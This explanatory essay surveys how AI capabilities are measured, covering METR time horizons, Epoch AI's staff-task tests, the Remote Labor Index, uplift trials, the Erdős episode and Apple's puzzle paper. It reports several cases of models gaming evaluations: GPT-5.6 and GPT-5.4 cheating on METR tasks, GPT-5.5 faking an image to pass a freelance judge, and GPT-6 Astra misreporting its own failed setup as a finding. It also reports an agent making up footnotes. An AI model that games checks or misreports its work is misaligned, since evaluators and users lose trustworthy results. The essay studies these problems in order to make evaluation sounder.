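Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible choice if the question is what the model did within the rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the resulting estimate, 11.3 hours, puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly, so this estimate could understate its capability. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. It would be better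 to close the loophole or reword the instructions, then run the task again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had shown a milder version of the problem. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news summary, gives the model's horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when cheating counts as success.

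METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. With no usable measurement of its own, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both make the conclusion plausible. But an argument from the trend is weakest for a model that departs from it, and an evaluation before release should be able to detect such a model.

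METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR says it understood that the review covered only confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

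The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because METR also has to look for cheating. METR says the six runs per task should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and some runs have to start again. Language models and keyword searches then flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several people review what they find. METR doesn't try to cover every model, and in May 2026 it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as having no estimate. If a developer releases a new model every two months, a two-week test takes up about a quarter of the time between releases.

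### Would more tasks solve the problem?

In April 2026, before the warning about the 16-hour limit, a critique on an online forum argued that the intervals on METR's measure were too wide to separate models of plainly different ability, that the measure had too few long tasks, and that METR didn't test models in Claude Code or Codex, the scaffolds that many programmers use.

The complaint about scaffolds was mistaken. METR had tested both products and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. The result surprised the critics, who corrected their post. It may not hold for every model, however. When METR changed its testing software in January, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old system, while three other models showed no such difference.

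METR's staff replied to the complaint about wide intervals that most of the uncertainty comes from the set of tasks, which all models share. If the long tasks happen to be unusually easy, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the models' order may still be right. Two models can therefore differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. This answers much of the complaint for models in the middle of the range, but it doesn't help compare two models that both pass nearly every long task.

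METR's staff agreed that there were too few long tasks. Long tasks are expensive to make and check, though the critics thought METR had the money to fix the shortage easily. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, timing three people on each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would cost $1.8 million, not counting anyone who gave up. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, argues that benchmarks in general become more expensive to create as models improve.

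Spending more on tasks also doesn't guarantee that they will stay hard. METR worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. In April, METR reported that agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks, including one program of 16,000 lines. According to a METR researcher, models had partly saturated the benchmark while its makers were still developing it, and its tasks were less similar to METR's other tasks than the makers had hoped. Very long tasks that a program can score tend to have exact specifications, and models are unusually good at such tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon can therefore finish some projects that would take a person weeks and still fail much shorter ones.

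In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could create enough similar tasks to measure agents' true horizons through the end of 2026.

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't use task lengths. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon" from July 2026, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

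A contest like this has no pass mark, so it can keep distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones for longer than a list of tasks can. But the figure for human effort is very uncertain, since it comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. The models also started from code that people had already improved dozens of times, which makes further gains difficult for anyone.

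### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update keeps the time horizon, with new diagnostics and robustness checks, and adds an index called the MCI, which has its own statistical model. An index can put models on one scale without a human completion time for every task, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. But a point on an index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work, which most people can picture.

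The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a program can check the answer, but this is harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. Evaluators face the same difficulty because they also need a way to decide whether the model succeeded.

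People scored METR's judgment tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

The result on evaluation design is good evidence that models can't yet replace METR's own researchers at designing evaluations, at least when prompted the way METR did. It is hard to say how far away they are, since every model scored zero and a person's first proposal might often fail to satisfy the same judges. The philosophy task is easier to interpret because it comes with a human comparison. But both results depend on the opinions of a few people, and other experts might grade differently. The new tasks cover work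 that models haven't mastered, but their results are less certain than those from METR's older tasks, which models can now mostly do.

Companies' records of their staff's work offer another check on the time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates are far below what a horizon of 16 hours or more would suggest. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

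Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index, so the comparison partly tests the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. Some of the gap is also to be expected from METR's own caveats. People who know a project well may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which could come from vaguer instructions, messier code or a different mix of tasks.

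## Top-scoring models tried on real work

Company records cover only the tasks that staff chose to hand to a model. Epoch AI instead picked tasks that its employees do regularly and gave them to leading models. In November 2026 it tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

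### Epoch's own jobs

In October, Epoch tested models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored the work against a rubric of the points on which it would judge an employee. The standard was strict, because Epoch could hand over a task only if a model scored 100%. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

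That doesn't mean the models could save Epoch 65% of the work, because the points they met may have been the easy ones, and one missed point can ruin the rest. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. Anyone who relied on that finding would have been misled, however well the rest of the work scored. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

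Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will understate how much of its staff's work the models can do.

Hong and colleagues add that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a human had submitted it. But people's work normally needs revision too. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a smaller test from February. The researcher Anson Ho gets many comments from colleagues on drafts, so Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on an article, over two rounds, but would still have preferred to rewrite it from scratch. In another task, a ChatGPT agent copied an article into a publishing site and made up the footnotes. Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, so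 better elicitation might have produced better work.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is much more enthusiastic about the same model that fell short in November. It calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that matches most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. For example, the model had turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console from a single prompt. The two assessments are compatible, because someone exploring a new model can be impressed by whatever it does well, while an employer needs a particular task done to a particular standard.

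### How the index makes one number from many benchmarks

Averaging benchmark scores would be misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

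A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the observed scores, then rescales them to convenient numbers.

Suppose the slope is 0.1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160, models rated 164 and 174 on the index would score about 60% and 80%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 120, they would score 98.8% and 99.6%. The easier benchmark would hardly separate these two models, though it could still separate older ones. The index can therefore track progress over years as successive benchmarks saturate, provided that enough models have scores on both old and new benchmarks.

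A single overall score doesn't show a model's strengths and weaknesses. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led on software benchmarks by 167 to 164. A software firm that chose by overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software.

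Small gaps on the index also deserve little weight. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart were giving Fable 5.1 a score of 166, which was two points more than Lee had given it, a difference as large as Astra's lead had been. The model presumably hadn't changed, but every new benchmark result can alter the fit.

### Paid freelance projects

Epoch's tasks come from one small employer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed the Remote Labor Index, which draws on a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Each project comes with a client's brief, any input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the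 automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's at least as good.

In October 2025, the best agent completed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the best result by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, which would be 99 projects, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, so chance can't explain the rise.

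Better elicitation may explain some of the increase. For the July results, the Center ran models in the coding agents that programmers use every day and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Each project could take up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.2% with a different scaffold and might have done better with this one. Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% in the same kind of setup, is a safer comparison for Fable 5, but Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

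These projects also give a reason not to apply METR's time horizons to work in general. Time horizons assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, but on these projects the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. The models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional, yet took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

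Fable 5.2 can match professionals on two fifths of freelance projects and still not meet Epoch's standard because both the tasks and the grading differ. A freelance brief usually contains what an outsider needs to know, whereas Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context for itself. A freelance project counts as a success if the AI's work is as good as one professional's, even if both have faults, but a model fails an Epoch task if it misses a single point on the rubric.

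Research is even harder to specify in a brief. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished AI papers. The researchers gave agents each paper's main question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then sent the results to the original authors, who rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents also stopped before spending half of their budget for model use.

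Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The records of what the agents did are more informative than the reviewers' verdicts, because ignoring an explicit limit on a paper's length is a mistake whatever the reviewer's taste.

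### Do people work faster with a better model?

A model that can't finish a job alone may still help someone who can. Measuring that help requires a randomized controlled trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

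The figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also depends on how quickly the Opus 4.6 group was still improving towards the end. If that group's progress had nearly stopped after five hours, a small advantage in quality would have let the Fable 5 group match its final result much earlier, and the speed-up would look large. The task also suits models because success can be measured exactly, by the program's running time. The pilot is good evidence that the newer model helped with this task, but 1.8 shouldn't be applied to research as a whole.

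In METR's best-known trial, from 2025, experienced open-source developers worked with early-2025 AI tools on some tasks and without AI on others, and METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. Bowley (2026) recounts in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had sped them up. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79% and found the data compatible with large effects in either direction. The trial was therefore much better evidence that developers misjudge their own speed than that AI slows them down.

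METR started a follow-up but couldn't get a reliable result. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so the remaining sample would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, according to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, which quotes METR's explanation. Some developers used several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though the new data were only "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Bowley corrected posts that presented the abandoned experiment as proof of an 18% gain.

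The November pilot avoids some of these problems. Nobody has to work without AI, and because there is only one task, participants can't hold back the tasks where they expect AI to help most. But later trials that follow this design will measure only the difference between one model and the next, not the total benefit of AI.

Surveys are easier to run, but the 2025 trial gives a reason to distrust them. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median answers implied that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR doubts that the effect is so large. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. These answers show that people value the tools highly, but developers who had been slowed down without noticing might have answered the same way.

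AI can also speed up a task without adding much to the value of the work. Suppose it lets an analyst make a chart in a tenth of the time, and the analyst then makes ten times as many. If nobody needs the extra charts, the value of the work has hardly changed.

### What do the benchmarks have in common?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is one of the better arguments that benchmarks measure something real. A wrong answer key in a mathematics test is unrelated to contamination in a science test, so whatever the two scores share should be more trustworthy than either score alone. The Epoch index relies on the same idea.

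The argument doesn't work for faults that the benchmarks share. If many of them use multiple-choice questions or require answers in a fixed format, a model that handles those formats well will score higher on all of those, and averaging the scores won't remove that advantage.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from the University of Oxford, examines another explanation, model size. Size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so scores would rise together even if the abilities behind them were separate. Similarly, reading and running speed both improve with age in children aged five to fifteen, so a statistician who didn't record age might conclude that one ability explains both.

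Social scientists usually analyse such data with latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities and ignore the size of the model. According to the thesis, the strongest "ability" they find in language models is largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists have a different method, based on scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size. The thesis finds that this method ignores measurement error and fits the particular benchmarks too closely. The thesis combines the two in a "structured capabilities model". In outline:

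ability = effect of size + other differences between models

benchmark score = effect of ability + measurement error

The thesis compared the three approaches on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The combined model fitted the data better than latent factor models after adjusting for its complexity, and the dominant factor that tracked model size disappeared. The combined model also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

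This is a weaker objection to benchmarks than it may seem, because the effect of size on scores isn't a fault in the test, as contamination is. A larger model may really be better at mathematics, in which case its higher score is correct. But the shared factor can't show which ability a given benchmark measures, since scores on a test of logic and a test of memory could track size equally well. Someone who wants to know whether a model is good for its size, or good at logic in particular, needs to separate the effect of size from the specific ability.

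The analysis would be hard to repeat on the models at the top of the Epoch index, because leading developers rarely publish their models' sizes. Size also matters less on its own now that a model can do better by reasoning for longer. The thesis checked its estimates against other benchmarks, so if all benchmarks leave out something that jobs require, such as gathering context, the check would miss it too. Only results from outside the benchmarks, like those from Epoch's staff tasks or the freelance projects, can reveal such a gap.

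### Rank, trend and the particular job

Rankings on the Epoch index seem to carry over to real work fairly well, though the evidence covers only three models, too few to establish a rule. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and, according to Anthropic's figures, did about equally well on the freelance projects. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, five points above Astra, and completed about twice as many projects.

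Rankings are less trustworthy when models are scored on slightly different sets of tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work that gives partial credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Perfect scores on the nine missing tasks would have closed the gap only if Fable averaged below about 25% on the other 113. Astra's lead is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

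An automated judge can rank models correctly and still badly overestimate how much work they can do. The Center for AI Safety built one for the freelance projects and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On newer models, it ranked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 correctly but gave them success rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still poor at operating the software needed to do so.

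Two tests of professional work can also give very different results for the same model. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 performed on par with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from many occupations. On the freelance projects, it matched the professional 2.5% of the time. Either figure alone would have supported a confident but misleading headline about whether AI could do people's jobs.

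Tests don't have to agree as closely to support claims about change over time, because a test that is too easy or too hard can still show improvement. But the test and the setup must stay the same, or the change must be too large for a better scaffold to explain. A rise from six freelance projects to 99 in 13 months is probably that large. It doesn't show that models improved equally fast at every kind of work in the index, and five points on the Epoch scale won't always correspond to a doubling of finished projects.

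A claim that a model can do a particular job should be tested on tasks from that job, judged by the employer's standard. Even then, the job can change as models take over parts of it. Epoch's staff have mostly prepared for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. Ho points out that if Claude became better at writing them, the hosts would still have to understand the questions and ask good follow-ups during the recording. A test of question-writing could justify giving Claude that task, but Epoch would have to test interviewing separately.

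## Two mistaken claims of 2025, one too high and one too low

Two prominent claims about AI in 2025 went beyond their evidence. In June, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles, and suggested the cause might be fundamental. In October, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics, but it had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

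### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them, soon on a public website that marks each one "open" or "solved". Some solutions are very hard to find. According to OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" meant in practice that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without success.

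Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that the episode began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT one of the open problems and it replied with a reference to a solution. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI. Together they had GPT-5 search for solutions to all of the nearly 700 problems marked open on the site. It found published solutions to ten and partial results on about ten others.

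OpenAI's staff at first described this kind of result accurately. On 11 October, the researcher Sébastien Bubeck joked that GPT-5 had solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". About a week later, he announced the larger set of results with the more ambiguous phrase "found solutions". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, was unambiguous. He wrote in a post, quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*, that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

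Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", explaining that GPT-5 had found papers Bloom hadn't known about, and that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Weil admitted misunderstanding a post by Sellke and deleted the claim. Bubeck also deleted a post, and later wrote that the excitement had been about helping researchers navigate existing knowledge. Marcus doubts that explanation in *Erdosgate*. The joke of 11 October counts in Bubeck's favour, since it made public that the solution was an old one, but the phrase "previously unsolved" has no such defence.

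Marcus also writes that, "oversimplifying slightly", GPT-5 had crawled the web for known answers. This makes the search sound easier than it was. Erdős had raised one of the ten problems in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt from a screenshot of the problem's page. The solution to another was in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and proves a more general result in different vocabulary. A third solution was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial results. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea to problem 848, which really was open. Sawhney and Sellke then settled it with the help of earlier suggestions from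 the site's users. Bloom, too, called the model's literature search "already useful and impressive enough".

An old proof can also be mistaken for new when a model produces it, even if nobody exaggerates. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes how two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of part of the answer, and they worked out the rest themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of GPT-5's part. When they started over and asked GPT-5 Pro the question, it found Alon's paper.

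Others repeated the mistake about the Erdős problems. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted what seemed to be the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem, number 333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled it. Problem 397, another supposed success, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

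### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted a test that avoided contamination and let them adjust the difficulty, so they chose four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of n disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

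To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves needed, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31 and ten take 1,023. The method stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

In the river-crossing puzzle, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for larger ones.

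Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and also ran OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to write out every move without tools, within a limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A program checked each answer. On easy puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on hard ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As the puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

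### Answers that were too long and puzzles with no solution

A reply appeared the same month. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. One objection was that the longest answers didn't fit within the token limit. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, which gives the following lengths:

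| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Share of the 64,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could have written out the moves for 13 disks, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, because the instructions required models to include the complete list of moves in their reasoning. Writing the 12-disk list in both the reasoning and the answer would take about 82,000 tokens.

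Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across without breaking the rules. The program still scored every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

Neither objection explains why the models failed on much smaller puzzles. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and the answer for eight disks takes up only 4% of the limit. Lawsen suggests that models chose to stop early, and cites one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves in the eight-disk answers, the first of which typically came at about move 40. In the river-crossing puzzle, models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three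 pairs need only 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all of the few attempts succeeded. This shows the models could produce the method. But such programs are very common, so a model could have reproduced one from its training data, and writing a program is different from carrying out its steps. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, the models did no better at listing the moves.

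Small slips could produce much of the apparent collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete all 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts, all 255 for eight disks in 8%, and all 1,023 for ten disks almost never. Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and it still collapsed, but a model can make slips without randomness. A fixed rate of slips can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about 100 correct moves on the ten-disk Hanoi puzzle but only about four in the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of the river crossing puzzle in training.

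The paper still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025, without tools, were unreliable at carrying out long exact procedures and at some short puzzles, even when they had enough space to answer. It meets part of Bowman's rule for reporting failures because it names the models. But it doesn't establish a barrier to reasoning in general, and Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

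### A test with unpublished answers

After the Erdős episode, anyone testing whether models could do new mathematics had to make sure the models weren't finding or remembering old proofs. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for this in February 2026. Eleven researchers chose ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already proved the answers, each in about five pages or less, but had never posted them online or presented them in a talk. They published the questions with encrypted answers, which they would unlock about a week later. Because the answers couldn't be read online, the models could use the internet freely.

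Before publishing, the researchers tried about 20 questions on leading models and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about. This precaution would have caught the Erdős mistake. Its drawback was that the trials sent the questions, though not the answers, to Google and OpenAI, which keep such data for a time. Given one attempt, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think struggled with many of the questions. Abouzaid and colleagues drew no conclusion from this about what models could never do. They expected further prompting to produce better answers, and said that ten questions with no grading scheme weren't a benchmark.

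The next batch, *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), was a formal benchmark that tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built around public models. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 proofs without knowing their source. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, though no single system necessarily solved all seven. This is still good evidence that, by mid-2026, AI systems could prove research-level statements whose proofs they could not have looked up.

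### The open problems of 2026

AI systems also began to solve previously unsolved problems. In January 2026 Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to settle Erdős problem 728, and nobody found an earlier proof. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 problems marked open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others, so old solutions still outnumbered new ones.

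The results soon became much more important. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance, a precaution it had not taken in October 2025. One of the nine, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended the paper to a top journal "without any hesitation".

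On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full hypothesis.

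These results don't make Weil's post true, because the ten solutions GPT-5 found were still other people's work. But anyone who concluded from the episode that language models could only look up mathematics would have been wrong within months. The Riemann proof also makes it hard to believe that Apple's puzzles revealed a general barrier to reasoning. It doesn't refute Apple's narrower finding, because Apple deliberately excluded tools, while Claude had software that could check its steps and a mathematician who directed the search. The proof also doesn't show that models are equally good at everything else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the abilities behind the proof may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

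Famous successes are also a poor guide to how often models succeed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) cite Terence Tao's warning that people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. (Bloom runs the problem site.) They selected 68 important conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) also addresses selective reporting, by testing models on conjectures drawn at random.

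### One unchecked result, one general conclusion

Weil and the Apple researchers erred in opposite directions, but both drew a general conclusion from a result without checking what had produced it. Weil took "GPT-5 found a solution" to mean that GPT-5 had worked it out. The Apple researchers took a score of zero to mean that the model couldn't reason, though a zero could also come from an answer too long for the model's output limit or a puzzle with no solution.

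The checks would have taken little work. Anyone who opened one of the ten references would have seen that a person had written the solution, in some cases decades earlier. For the river crossing, a short program could have searched every arrangement. Six pairs make 12 people, and each person and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements. Multiplying the number of Hanoi moves by the tokens per move would have revealed the other fault.

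These checks wouldn't have changed the results at eight disks, which were real. The mistake there was to generalize from a few puzzles to all reasoning, and the remedy was to test the same models on other kinds of task, or at least to make a narrower claim. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao offers a template for such claims, in which "some AI tools" will, at "some expense" and with "some level of human supervision", accomplish some tasks in some fields with some rate of success. The author replaces each "some" with specifics. Weil's claim would have become that GPT-5, in a search by two mathematicians, found published solutions to ten of nearly 700 problems, which few people would have misunderstood.

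### Why mathematics settles claims quickly

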